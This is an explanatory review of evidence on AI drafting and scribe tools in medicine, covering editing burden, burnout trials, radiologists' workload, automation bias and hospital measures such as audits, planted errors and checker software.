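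Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated how much editing AI-drafted replies would need. They matched each draft, sentence by sentence, with a clinician's reply to the same message. They counted unmatched sentences in the draft as text the clinician would have to delete, and unmatched sentences in the clinician's reply as text the clinician would have to add. For example, if a draft has ten sentences, the clinician's reply has four, and two match, the clinician could keep 20% of the draft, which would supply 50% of the reply.

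On 300 real messages, three small language models without any special training did much worse than that on average. Clinicians could have kept about 7% of the draft, which would have supplied about 26% of their reply. The drafts did much better on broad themes, such as offering reassurance or explaining a test result, but they tended to differ from the clinicians' replies in what they said about suitable topics. The models were particularly poor at asking the patient questions.

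These are estimates, since no clinician edited the drafts. The method assumes that clinicians would edit each draft until it matched their own reply, although two good replies can differ a lot. The oncologists at Mass General Brigham were content to keep much of what GPT-4 had written, so real editing is probably lighter than estimated. But some of the difference may be text that a careful doctor would have changed. The models were also small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, so stronger models may do better.

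Longer drafts take more work to check. In *Editing with AI* (2025), a study of doctors correcting AI answers to patients' questions, one doctor called the answers "a maze of information". Of 84 corrections, 63 deleted redundant detail, 43 added something missing and 27 fixed content that was wrong or ambiguous. Some corrections did more than one of these.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* reports that adapting the models to how individual physicians write could reduce editing by 26%. Tim Burdick, a family doctor on the team, guesses that drafts will help substantially only when doctors have to edit less than 30% of the content. If they have to change 75%, he says, writing from scratch may be quicker. The team has not yet measured how long the editing takes.

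The amount of editing is also a poor guide to how much a particular edit matters. One of the Dartmouth messages came from a 32-year-old woman who was taking a drug for acid reflux and had constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet. Her physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. A doctor who checked only whether the diet advice was sound would probably have sent the draft.

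## Whether the tools reduce workload and burnout

An AI scribe drafts notes that a doctor would otherwise type, but the doctor has to check the draft, so the scribe reduces workload only if checking takes less effort than typing. Hospitals often hope it will also reduce burnout. Two randomised trials have tested both effects.

### Two randomised trials of AI scribes

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to one of two scribes (Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla) or to their usual way of writing notes. The two-month trial ran at UCLA Health from November 2024 to January 2025. The table shows the difference from the usual-care group, with 95% confidence intervals.

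| | DAX | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Time writing notes | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) |
| Task load (0 to 400) | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |
| Work exhaustion (0 to 4) | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |
| Mini-Z, a survey of stress and burnout (10 to 50, higher is better) | +2.83 (+1.28 to +4.37) | +2.69 (+1.14 to +4.23) |

Physicians with DAX saved hardly any time but reported at least as much relief as those with Nabla. The relief may come from something other than saved time, such as being able to look at the patient instead of the keyboard. It may also come partly from expectation, because the physicians knew which group they were in. Those with a new tool may have rated an ordinary week more favorably because they expected it to help, while disappointment may have lowered the ratings of those without one. Lukac and colleagues describe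 the wellbeing results as potential improvements that need confirmation in larger trials.

The reductions in task load were also modest. The score is the sum of four ratings, each on a 100-point scale, so a fall of 39.9 is about 10 points per rating and a fall of 31.7 is about 8. Ten points per rating is roughly Gong and colleagues' threshold for a difference that matters.

Low use may explain some of this, since physicians used the scribes in only about 30% of visits. If all of Nabla's time saving came from those visits, and their notes would otherwise have taken as long to write as the rest, Nabla cut writing time in those visits by about 32% (9.5% ÷ 0.295). But physicians could choose when to use it and may have picked the visits where it helped most.

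*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a trial at the University of Wisconsin's health system in which all 66 clinicians got an AI scribe called Abridge. The researchers randomly assigned them to start in week 1, 7 or 13 (Rethinking Clinical Trials, *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026*, 2026), and those still waiting served as the comparison group.

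The trial used the Stanford index, scored from 1 to 5 instead of 0 to 4. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that the burnout score was 0.44 points lower with the scribe (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.62), a fall of nearly a fifth from a starting average of about 2.5. Professional fulfilment did not rise significantly. Clinicians spent about 21 fewer minutes a day on notes. Work outside working hours fell by half an hour a day, but when the researchers left out the most extreme 3% of observations, the fall shrank to about 11 minutes and was no longer significant.

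Afshar and Baumann also report that the share of clinicians with high exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. Those percentages match 37 of 66 people and 23 of 65, so they appear to compare everyone before and after. That is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison. The scribe's effect did not fade over the 24 weeks, but from week 13 everybody had the scribe, so there was no comparison group.

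The Wisconsin trial enrolled only clinicians who were willing to use the scribe. Its result is a reasonable estimate of the benefit for clinicians who want a scribe, but it is probably too high for a hospital that gives one to everybody.

### What volunteers and missing control groups do to the figures

Most of the large falls in burnout come from studies that surveyed clinicians before and after they got an AI scribe, without a comparison group. Olson, Meeker and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, did this at six US health systems. After 30 days with the Abridge scribe, the share of clinicians with burnout had fallen from 51.9% to 38.8%.

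The share of clinicians with burnout fell by a quarter, but Olson and colleagues also describe this as 74% lower odds of burnout, which sounds far larger. The two percentages correspond to odds of 1.08 and 0.63, a fall of about 41%. The 74% comes from a model that estimates the change in odds for an individual clinician, after allowing for lasting differences between clinicians. Such models usually give more extreme odds ratios than those calculated from group percentages.

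The 13-point fall in burnout counts only people who completed both surveys. Of 451 participants, 272 (60.3%) did so, and only 186 of them were in the burnout analysis because one health system didn't ask about burnout. A doctor who gave up on the scribe early would have little reason to complete the second survey. If those who dropped out had started with the same burnout rate and not improved, the fall across everyone would have been about 8 points (13.1 × 0.603) instead of 13.

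The participants were also volunteers. People who volunteer for a scribe tend to expect it to help, which can bias their answers. Some probably volunteer when their paperwork is at its worst, and a better month often follows a bad one whatever software they use. In a before-and-after study, this improvement, called regression to the mean, looks like a benefit of the tool.

The UCLA trial shows how much a control group can matter. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, physicians using Nabla cut their average time per note by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49. The control group, which had no new software, cut theirs by 18 seconds, so the scribe was likely responsible for only about 23 of the 41 seconds. Without a control group, the researchers would have credited it with all 41. Burnout scores could also change without a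 scribe, and probably more easily, since they depend on how people feel when they answer.

The survey methods Olson's team used could have shifted the answers in the same direction. The surveys were not anonymous, and the vendor sent them out for five of the six health systems. The follow-up questions about writing notes began with the words "With Abridge", reminding respondents what they were judging. Abridge is also among the authors' affiliations, although the two researchers who did the analysis received no payment from it.

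Other uncontrolled studies have similar weaknesses. *Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation Platform for Clinicians* (Stults, Deng and colleagues, 2025) covers 100 clinicians hand-picked by the Californian health system Sutter Health, including clinical leaders and enthusiasts for medical software. Gong and colleagues note that Sutter is also an investor in Abridge. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, 2026) covers 79 volunteers in Hawaii. The table also includes three studies, by You, Pelletier, Misurac and their respective colleagues, that Gong and colleagues summarise. Some of the headcounts are calculated from the published percentages.

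| Study | People with burnout scores | Burnt out before | Burnt out after |
|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | 265 | 50.6% | 29.4% |
| Olson and colleagues | 186 | 51.9% | 38.8% |
| Harvey | 79 | 59.5% | 50.6% |
| Stults and colleagues | 57 | 42.1% | 35.1% |
| Pelletier and colleagues | 51 | 54.9% | 33.3% |
| Misurac and colleagues | 35 | 69% | 43% |

Burnout fell in all six studies, which is some evidence that the scribes help. But all six relied on before-and-after surveys of people who had the scribe, so the agreement could partly reflect a shared bias. Several of the changes also involve very few people. There were four fewer clinicians with burnout in the Sutter study and seven fewer in Harvey's, and the change in Harvey's was not statistically significant.

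Harvey's volunteers felt they had saved much more time than the record system's logs showed. Before the pilot, 25 of them said they spent eight hours or more a week on notes outside clinic hours, and afterwards only six did. Among the 45 who used the scribe most, logged work outside normal hours fell by 3.6 minutes a day, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison isn't exact, because the survey covered everyone and the logs only the frequent users, but frequent users should have gained the most. Harvey suggests the scribe may relieve people mentally even when it saves little time, which would also fit the DAX results.

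### What the pooled results add

Gong and colleagues reviewed 21 studies, 13 of them on scribes, with 2,885 health professionals in total. They pooled three studies of burnout, with 502 people, and found an odds ratio of 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.86). In a clinic where half of the doctors are burnt out, that ratio would lower the share to about 32%.

The confidence interval describes the average effect. A hospital deciding whether to buy a scribe also needs the prediction interval, which estimates how far its own result might be from that average. For burnout, the prediction interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.06 to 3.82. If half of the doctors are burnt out to begin with, between 6% and 79% could be burnt out afterwards.

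The interval is so wide mainly because there were only three studies. They agreed closely with each other, but three results say very little about how much a fourth might differ, and the formula allows for this with a large multiplier. On the logarithmic scale that researchers use for odds ratios, the calculation is roughly

−0.75 ± 12.7 × 0.164 = −2.83 to 1.33

which converts back to about 0.06 to 3.8. With many studies the multiplier would be close to 2, and the same spread would give an interval from about 0.34 to 0.66. The wide interval is therefore a sign of how little evidence there is. It doesn't mean that scribes have been seen to triple the odds of burnout anywhere.

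Neither interval corrects for bias that the studies share. None of the three studies in the burnout pool, by Olson, You, Pelletier and their colleagues, had a control group. Gong and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as low for burnout and moderate for cognitive workload.

Two details in the review by Gong and colleagues make the evidence for scribes look stronger than it is. The review reports workload reductions of 14 to 40 points on a 100-point scale, but the 40 seems to be the UCLA result for DAX, which was measured on a 400-point scale. The review also says that every pooled result concerns scribes, but one of the three studies pooled for exhaustion appears to be Garcia and colleagues' study of drafted replies to patients. In that study, average task load fell from 61 to 47 in five weeks, with adoption of about 20%. Such a large drop with so little use again suggests that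 clinicians' expectations play a part.

None of the 21 studies used a validated measure of how much effort checking takes or how much clinicians overtrust the software. Gong and colleagues therefore conclude that the evidence can't show whether AI reduces clinicians' mental burden or moves it from writing to checking.

The usual workload questions could easily miss a shift from writing notes to checking them. Olson and colleagues asked how mentally demanding it was to write notes, how rushed the writing felt and how hard people had to work at it. The average score fell from 7.1 to 4.5 out of 10. A doctor whose software writes the notes could truthfully report that writing has become easy and still spend the evening checking drafts against a fading memory of the day's patients. The score would also fall if the doctor hardly read the drafts. In the Macquarie prescribing experiment, students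 who missed dangerous medicines reported lower mental load than those who caught them.

Xiao, He and colleagues (2026) reached similar conclusions about burnout in a broader review, *Evidence on artificial intelligence-assisted clinical documentation and healthcare workers' emotional wellbeing*, which covered 35 studies, 31 of them from the United States. They classed 23 as mainly favourable and 12 as mixed. Clinicians most often reported that paperwork felt lighter and took less mental effort, but results on burnout varied a lot. The mixed findings mostly concerned the need to edit drafts, worries about accuracy, and notes that no longer sounded like the clinician's own.

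### Burnout among radiologists who use AI

A scribe takes over a task that most doctors would gladly give up. With image-reading software, the radiologist usually still reads the whole scan and then has to deal with the software's marks. There is therefore less reason to expect this software to reduce workload or burnout, and the evidence that it does is weaker.

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout*, surveyed 6,726 radiologists at hospitals across China from May to October 2023. About 45% used AI regularly or consistently to interpret images. After adjustment for workload, age, job satisfaction and other differences, these users' odds of burnout were 1.20 times those of other radiologists (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.30). The odds ratio was 1.17 for regular users and 1.39 for consistent users. After weighting to make the groups comparable,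 40.9% of AI users were burnt out, against 38.6% of the rest, a difference of 2.3 percentage points.

The added risk was greatest for AI users who also had a high workload or a low acceptance of AI. Software may add the most strain when people have no time for it or don't want it. But among consistent users, the odds ratio did not rise steadily with workload. It was 1.73 at low workload, 1.24 at medium and 1.60 at high, with wide margins of error. Low acceptance could also result from burnout, since the earlier survey of Chinese radiology residents linked burnout symptoms with less favourable views of AI.

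Fang and colleagues also surveyed Chinese hospital staff but came to the opposite conclusion. *Radiologist burnout* (Parikh and Lexa, 2026) describes their survey of radiologists and technologists at 68 public hospitals, in which radiologists who had used AI for longer were less burnt out. Fang and colleagues recommend encouraging AI use to prevent burnout.

Liu and colleagues' survey asked how often radiologists used AI, while Fang and colleagues' survey looked at how long they had been using it. Both results could be true if the software is a strain at first and people get used to it. Alternatively, radiologists who found it a strain may have stopped using it or left their jobs, leaving mostly long-term users whom it suits. Parikh and Lexa think differences in length of use may explain part of the conflict, but consider the evidence too limited for a firm conclusion.

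### Why a single survey can't show direction

Both surveys were cross-sectional (researchers questioned each person only once), so, like the surveys of burnout and medical error, they cannot establish cause and effect. Exhausted radiologists may turn to AI for help, or busy hospitals may both buy more software and wear out their staff.

The last possibility alone could produce a gap like the one Liu and colleagues found. Suppose AI has no effect on anyone's burnout, and 45% of 1,000 radiologists in busy departments are burnt out, compared with 35% of 1,000 in quiet ones. Suppose also that 60% of the radiologists in busy departments use AI, but only 30% of those in quiet ones do.

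| | Busy departments | Quiet departments | Burnt out overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI users | 270 of 600 | 105 of 300 | 41.7% |
| Others | 180 of 400 | 245 of 700 | 38.6% |

AI users come out three points worse even though the software did them no harm.

AI users in the Chinese survey were busier. They worked a median of 45 hours a week, compared with 40 for the others, and read 131 images a day, compared with 100. Liu and colleagues adjusted for this, but their workload score rated each of five factors only 0 or 1, so it couldn't distinguish a busy radiologist from an extremely busy one. After weighting, AI users still worked two more hours a week and read eight more images a day. This remaining difference is small, but it might help to explain the gap in burnout, which is also small.

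The same caution applies when a cross-sectional result favours the software. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening*, a rapid review, reports that burnout did not change significantly overall in a group of primary care clinicians. Those who used the DAX scribe in more than 60% of visits were less disengaged from their work than those who used it less often. The scribe may have kept them engaged, but engaged clinicians may also be more likely to keep using new software.

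To establish the direction of causation, researchers could randomize the order in which radiology departments introduce AI, as was done in Wisconsin, and survey the same radiologists before and after.

### Longer reading times for prostate scans

Wenderott and colleagues (2024) compared radiologists' work at a German university hospital before and after the introduction of AI software that marked suspicious areas on prostate MRI scans. Gong and colleagues, who summarise the study, report that average reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes and diagnostic performance improved, while radiologists' workload ratings did not change significantly.

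Each scan took 47% longer, so a radiologist would spend over an hour more on ten scans. The extra time could be a good sign if radiologists spent it checking the marks against the images, and it may partly explain why diagnosis improved. It could also be due to awkward software. The study covered 91 cases in one department and had no separate control group, so the increase may differ elsewhere.

Other image readers have saved time, but the combined evidence is unconvincing. Parikh and Lexa cite a review of 48 studies of AI in medical imaging. About 67% of the studies that measured time reported a reduction, but when the reviewers pooled comparable studies, they found no significant effect. More than half of the 48 studies had declared or potential conflicts of interest.

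Parikh and Lexa also describe how software can create work. Some radiologists who disagree with a false mark now write a sentence in their report explaining why, because the mark may stay in the patient's permanent record. They may also expect more blame in court for missing something the software found. If software takes over the normal scans, the radiologist is left with difficult ones all day, much as Bainbridge predicted for plant operators.

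The effects of alerts and decision aids on workload vary just as widely. The children's sepsis tool raised workload scores by 14 points, whereas in a simulation by Sanderson and colleagues, which Gong and colleagues include, a guide to massive blood transfusion lowered them from 64.5 to 57.1. The guide helped staff with a hard decision they already had to make, while a sepsis alert often prompts staff to consider sepsis when nobody on the ward had suspected it.

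### Where the saved time goes

The largest study of time savings from AI scribes appeared in *JAMA* in April 2026. Rotenstein and colleagues followed 8,581 clinicians at five US academic health systems, of whom 1,809 adopted a scribe. HealthDay's *AI Scribe Use Modestly Reduces Clinical Documentation Time* (2026) reports that, per eight hours of scheduled patient care, adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation and 13.4 fewer minutes in the health record overall. Adopters also saw 0.49 more patients a week.

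The study compared adopters with colleagues who had no scribe, which makes it much stronger than a before-and-after survey. But at four of the five sites clinicians chose whether to adopt, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Many adopters used the scribe for fewer than half of their notes. The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* reports 780 such clinicians and 577 who used it for at least half, but gives no figure for the rest. Healthcare Dive reports that frequent users saved more time, cutting documentation by 27 minutes.

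Even so, most of the computer work remains. Before adoption, primary care clinicians spent about an hour in the record for every hour of patient care, according to NEJM Clinician. For adopters as a whole, the scribe removed about two minutes per hour of care.

The extra visits probably took up much of the time saved. Clinicians saw 0.49 more patients a week, an increase of 1.7%. If those visits took as long as the others, they would fill about 8 minutes of an eight-hour clinic day (480 × 0.017), or half of the 16 minutes saved on documentation. Total time in the record fell by 2.6 minutes less than documentation time, so those minutes went to other work in the record.

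Adopters did not spend less time in the record outside working hours, the part of the job many doctors most want to be rid of. The researchers suggested, according to Healthcare Dive, that clinicians may have used the time they saved to answer messages or check their documentation for accuracy. Nobody measured how much of that time went to checking, but *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, a study of 17 family physicians, found that they spent a nontrivial amount of time tidying up the scribe's notes.

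Smaller studies with comparison groups show similar results. In *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, clinicians in a three-month pilot spent a median of 2.4 fewer minutes in the record per appointment than similar colleagues, but they did not spend less time in it after hours.

*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) analysed 10,344 visits to Stanford's emergency department. When physicians used the scribe, they spent 73 fewer seconds on documentation during the shift but 9 more after it had ended. The extra 9 seconds are too few to matter for workload. Physicians may have put off some of the checking until after the shift, when they would remember less of the conversation, but the study didn't record what they were doing in that time.

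Preiksaitis and colleagues calculate that the scribe would save about 24 minutes a shift if a physician used it for all 20 patients. Physicians used it for 18% of patients, which would save between four and five minutes a shift. They tended to choose younger and less seriously ill patients, so the saving might be different for other patients. The researchers adjusted for age and severity, and the result held up in several tests for other differences between the visits.

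Hospitals can also use AI scribes to raise revenue or cut costs. Healthcare Dive puts the extra revenue from scribes in the *JAMA* study at $167 a month per clinician. Afshar and Baumann report that the number of clinicians with a remote human scribe at the University of Wisconsin fell from 250 to 35 as AI scribes spread, which cut costs by $4.4 million. Doctors who used to type every note gain from the change, but those who had a human scribe may gain nothing, because human scribes can also save a lot of time. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a human scribe programme at two emergency departments where documentation time fell by 36%.

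### How relief and extra patients could affect checking

If a scribe does reduce a doctor's workload, the doctor could finish the clinic earlier, go home less exhausted and check the next day's drafts more carefully. Fewer errors would then reach the record, so colleagues would also have less work sorting them out.

The two randomised trials measured the first step in this loop, whether the scribe reduces exhaustion. Nobody has measured whether less exhausted doctors catch more errors in their drafts. This is plausible, but the sleep-deprived students in Berlin checked their decision aid more carefully than rested ones did. As their exhaustion eases, doctors could also come to trust a scribe that is usually right and check its drafts less.

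A stepped trial like the one in Wisconsin could test this. At each survey, the researchers could give all participants, including those still waiting for a scribe, the same number of drafted notes with planted errors. If participants who already had a scribe caught more errors, the benefit of relief would probably outweigh the harm from familiarity.

The opposite loop starts when managers notice that doctors are finishing earlier and add patients to their lists. The doctor then has more drafts to check and less time for each, and feels as stretched as before. Giving up the scribe becomes difficult, even if its drafts are poor, because the doctor needs it to get through the longer list.

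Researchers have so far linked scribes to only a small increase in visits, half a patient a week. This is an average, so some clinics may have added many patients and others none, and hospitals could raise their targets to get a return on what they pay for scribes. Olson and colleagues already asked clinicians whether they could fit in another patient if urgently needed, and reported greater agreement as an improvement. It is unknown how much closer an extra patient brings a doctor to the point where they can no longer check notes carefully. The experiments on time pressure gave conflicting results, and none tested doctors checking drafted notes from their own visits.

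The missing measurements matter more than the measurement of visits. Suppose a doctor catches 90% of errors. Under the missed-error formula, the 1.7% rise in visits would increase missed errors by 1.7%, while a change of one percentage point in the catch rate, to 91% or 89%, would change them by 10%. If four patients were added to a list of twenty, the catch rate would have to rise to nearly 92% to keep the number of missed errors the same.

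## Ways to keep checking reliable when staff are stretched

Removing useless alerts helps with prescribing warnings, but drafted notes and marked scans need other measures. Most of the evidence for these measures is indirect, because it comes from experiments on why people miss errors, which seldom tested a remedy on busy clinicians.

### Warnings and training

The easiest measure is to tell staff that the tool makes mistakes, which takes a line on the screen or an hour of training. It is probably also the weakest. Researchers warned the Macquarie students and the people in the flight simulator that the software could be wrong. The students still missed most of the dangerous medicines it failed to flag, and the simulator participants with steadily reliable software missed most of its failures.

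Neither experiment had a group that received no warnings, so the warnings may have prevented some errors. But Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded in their review that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

More specific training might do better. A hospital could show doctors where its own AI scribe makes mistakes, instead of telling them that AI can be wrong. The audit by Fox and colleagues found errors most often in the allergies and medicines. *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?* (Bala, 2026), a commentary by an analyst at a medical billing company, advises doctors to check medicines and diagnoses first. That is sensible advice for a doctor with ninety seconds to check a note. But the pattern of errors can change whenever the vendor updates the software, and doctors using an old list would then check the wrong lines.

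### Asking for the clinician's view first

Software can hold back its answer until the clinician has entered one. The clinician can then compare the two answers and look again if they differ.

The evidence for having clinicians form their own view before seeing a tool's advice is better than the evidence for warnings, though it comes from comparing different experiments. The GPs who wrote their own prescription before seeing any advice rarely switched from a right answer to a wrong one. In the luggage experiments, an aid reduced the harm from time pressure only when its advice came after people's own judgement. However, a weak first view doesn't protect people much. In the face-matching experiment, people who had been guessing adopted the software's errors far more often than those who had felt certain.

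How much time it adds for clinicians to make their own judgment before seeing a tool's output depends on the tool. A doctor prescribing a drug has to choose one anyway, so showing the tool's advice afterwards adds little time. A radiologist can read the scan first and then turn on the tool's marks, but this means looking at the scan a second time. A clinician who wrote their own note before reading an automated scribe's draft would lose the time the scribe is meant to save.

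A quicker version for notes would be for the doctor to jot down the main diagnosis, any change of medicine and any allergy as the patient leaves, before opening the draft. At 20 seconds a patient, doing this for 20 patients a day would use nearly seven of the 16 minutes a day that scribes saved in the large *JAMA* study. It should help most with omissions, because a doctor who has written "weight loss" can see that the draft doesn't mention it. It is unclear whether doctors would still be doing it by the fourth month.

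### Linking each statement to its source

An AI scribe can link each sentence of a note to the part of the transcript it came from, so the doctor can click on "no known drug allergies" and read what the patient said. This makes it quicker to find the evidence, a step that hurried people may otherwise skip.

The formula from *Counting the Bandages* gives an idea of what this could be worth. Suppose 5% of notes contain an error, and missing one does as much harm as 200 minutes of lost work. If λ, the ease of finding an error, is 0.5 per minute, the best checking time is

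t = ln(q × L × λ ÷ c) ÷ λ = ln(0.05 × 200 × 0.5 ÷ 1) ÷ 0.5 ≈ 3.2 minutes

and the doctor catches 80% of the errors. If the links double λ to 1, the best time falls to 2.3 minutes and the catch rate rises to 90%. Most other measures buy a higher catch rate with the doctor's time, whereas this one could save time as well. The figures are invented, and real links may not double anything.

Links have three problems. People may find the evidence and still not use it, as many of the Macquarie students did. An omission leaves no sentence to click on, so the software would also have to show the parts of the conversation that it left out of the note. The transcript may also be wrong. If the software transcribes "five hundred" as "fifty", the link will lead to a transcript that agrees with the note, and the doctor would need the recording or the patient's drug list to find the mistake.

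### Pointing out doubtful items

Software can also flag its least certain results or give no answer in those cases. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) gives the example of a bone marrow cell that a model rates as 52% likely to be a plasma cell and 48% likely to be something else. Most software would simply label it a plasma cell, though doctors use the count of these cells to help diagnose myeloma, a blood cancer. Gitau argues that the model should show its uncertainty or pass the cell to an expert.

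Marking a model's low-confidence answers only works if its confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Gitau notes that neural networks for medical images tend to be overconfident. The model's confident errors matter most to a hurried reader, and they are left unmarked.

Marks also draw attention away from everything else, as the false alarms did in the Macquarie experiment. Suppose a doctor catches 75% of errors in an unmarked note. With highlighting, the doctor catches 95% of the errors in highlighted passages but only 45% of those elsewhere. The highlighting then has to cover 60% of all errors just to break even:

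0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 45% = 75%

A hospital can estimate that share from an audit before switching the highlighting on. It could also highlight every dose and allergy, where errors could be serious, instead of the passages with the highest model uncertainty. That would leave errors elsewhere unmarked, but it doesn't depend on how well the model's uncertainty predicts its errors.

Gitau also wants clinicians to confirm AI recommendations explicitly before they enter the record, and wants screens that make disagreement easy. The second proposal seems more important, because a mandatory confirmation adds only a click and could become as automatic as dismissing an alert. Modi's opinion article on hospital management, *When AI Becomes Extra Work* (2026), describes organisations where clinicians feel they have to explain more when they ignore AI advice than when they follow it. A tired clinician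 will notice that following it is less work. Screens should probably require a typed reason for both accepting and rejecting the advice, or for neither.

### Audits and planted errors

Hospitals can't judge any of these measures without knowing their catch rate, the share of a tool's errors that clinicians catch, and few are likely to know it. They can't work it out from edit logs alone. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, suggest recording review time alongside edits. This helps to estimate how much work the checking takes, but it doesn't show whether a doctor read the note, which may be open for two minutes while the doctor talks to a nurse.

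An audit compares the recording, the draft and the signed note. Its great advantage is that it uses real errors, but it needs a lot of notes. At the Davis pilot's rate of serious errors (5.3% of drafts), an auditor would have to review nearly 1,900 drafts to find 100 of them, which would take more than 300 hours at ten minutes each. With 100 errors and a catch rate of 75%, the margin of error would still be about 8 percentage points either way. That is precise enough for a hospital to detect that something is badly wrong, but not to compare one doctor with another.

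Running the software silently for a few weeks is a cheaper start. Poursoltan and colleagues describe this as logging the outputs without showing them to staff, so that reviewers can measure how often the drafts are wrong. Once doctors start using the drafts, the hospital can count genuine corrections and divide:

catch rate = corrections ÷ (drafts × error rate)

If 1,000 drafts contain 50 errors and doctors correct 30, the catch rate is 60%. The estimate will be wrong if the vendor changes the software between the two counts, or if the hospital treats style edits as corrections.

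Auditors also need to check who was right when the person and the software disagree. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which AI extracted hospital quality measures from patients' charts. Nearly half of the discrepancies between the AI and the human reviewers were human mistakes. A hospital that treats the clinician's version as correct would count those mistakes as software errors.

Planting errors takes far fewer notes, since 100 planted errors need only 100 drafts. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. Planted errors might also keep people alert. In the flight simulator, people caught far more failures when the software's reliability varied than when it was constant. This suggests that people watch more closely when they have recently seen a tool fail, although varying a tool's reliability isn't the same as planting errors in otherwise good output.

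A planted error in a real patient's note is dangerous, though. The software would have to reveal and remove it the moment the doctor signs, before a pharmacist or another doctor can act on it, and a single failure could harm someone. Practice notes for invented patients avoid this risk, but doctors would know they were being tested and would have no memory of the visit to rely on. Frequent planted errors also inflate the catch rate. Planted errors are therefore probably better for comparing two screen designs, or mornings with evenings, than for estimating how many real errors doctors miss.

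### Protected time and smaller lists

Managers can reserve time for checking or limit the number of patients on a list. Bala asks whether a practice's schedule leaves room for review or "quietly assumes the AI got it right". Modi recommends putting some of the gains from AI back into staffing.

Reserving one minute to check each of 20 notes takes 20 minutes a day, more than the 16 minutes of documentation time that scribes saved on average. In an eight-hour clinic with 20 patients, that is also nearly as long as one 24-minute appointment. The main reason to expect resistance is that an employer that protects this time gives up most or all of the extra capacity it may have bought the scribe to create.

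The experiments on time pressure suggest that extra time would help in some tasks, but their results differ on how much. The formula predicts a larger benefit, since halving the value of a minute halves the number of missed errors, but it assumes that people use the minute to check. The students in the prescribing experiment did badly even without a time limit, so time alone is evidently not enough. A doctor given a protected half hour at six o'clock may also spend it on messages or go home.

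When doctors check a tool's output may matter as much as whether they have time to check it. A minute of checking straight after a visit, while the doctor remembers the conversation, should catch more errors than a minute at the end of the day. Short gaps between patients would therefore be better than one block in the evening, although clinics that run late tend to lose those gaps first.

Capping the number of patients per doctor protects checking time better than reserving a slot for it, because staff can fill a reserved slot with an urgent case. A cap is also the most expensive of these measures, and it makes patients wait longer. Before imposing one, a hospital would want to know how long a doctor's list can get before the doctor catches a smaller share of the tools' errors, which it can learn only by measuring.

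### Moving routine checks to software

All of these measures are meant to get more out of human attention. The alternative is to reduce how much attention checking requires. A second program could compare every drafted note with the transcript, the allergy list and the last set of prescriptions, and alert the doctor only when it finds a discrepancy. Because the program doesn't get tired, it checks the last note of the day in the same way as the first.

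The case for this has grown as models have improved. If nearly half of the discrepancies in the quality-measure study were human mistakes, the software and the people were probably about equally accurate on that task, leaving aside errors that both made. Some health systems already let software act first. Poursoltan and colleagues mention a programme in Utah that allows AI models to refill prescriptions. They distinguish three types of use. In "human-in-the-loop" use, a person reviews each output before anything happens. In "human-on-the-loop" use, the software acts and staff review selected cases afterwards. In fully automated use, staff deal only with the cases the software passes to them. Poursoltan and colleagues don't consider more automation better in itself, and they expect that for many tools a person should still review each output.

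One objection is that two systems may make the same mistakes. A checker that reads the same faulty transcript as the scribe will approve the same wrong dose. The two may also rely on similar language models. Software can also share people's weaknesses. For example, the AI models tested by Fox and colleagues had trouble with omissions.

Suppose 2,000 notes contain 100 errors, and a doctor reading them all catches 75. The checker catches 80 of the errors and raises false alarms on 4% of the clean notes, so it flags 156 notes. The doctor catches 90% of the errors in flagged notes.

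| Arrangement | Notes the doctor reads | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 2,000 | 25 |
| Doctor reads everything, and finds the errors that the checker missed no harder than others | 2,000 | 13 |
| Doctor reads everything, but misses 60% of the errors that the checker missed | 2,000 | 20 |
| Doctor reads only the flagged notes | 156 | 28 |
| Doctor reads only the flagged notes, and the checker catches 90 errors | 166 | 19 |

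Shared blind spots remove more than half of the benefit of the second check, but not all of it. The last two rows matter more for an overloaded clinic. With the weaker checker, the doctor reads 8% of the notes and misses slightly more errors than before, but with the better one the doctor misses fewer. A clinic whose doctors catch only half of the errors because they are exhausted would gain from either checker.

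These figures leave out how serious the errors are, which could change the answer. They also hold only if the doctor deals properly with the flags. About half of the flags here are false alarms, a much lower share than for sepsis alerts, but a checker that flagged 15% of clean notes would produce nearly 300 false alarms, and doctors are usually tempted to dismiss flags when so many are false.

Someone also has to settle the disagreements, so Poursoltan and colleagues want hospitals to measure how much follow-up work remains for staff and whether the software passes on the right cases. The cases that reach doctors will be harder on average. A doctor who sees only those may lose the sense of what a normal note or slide looks like, a risk Gitau raises for pathologists. The doctor's signature would also no longer mean that anyone had read the whole note.

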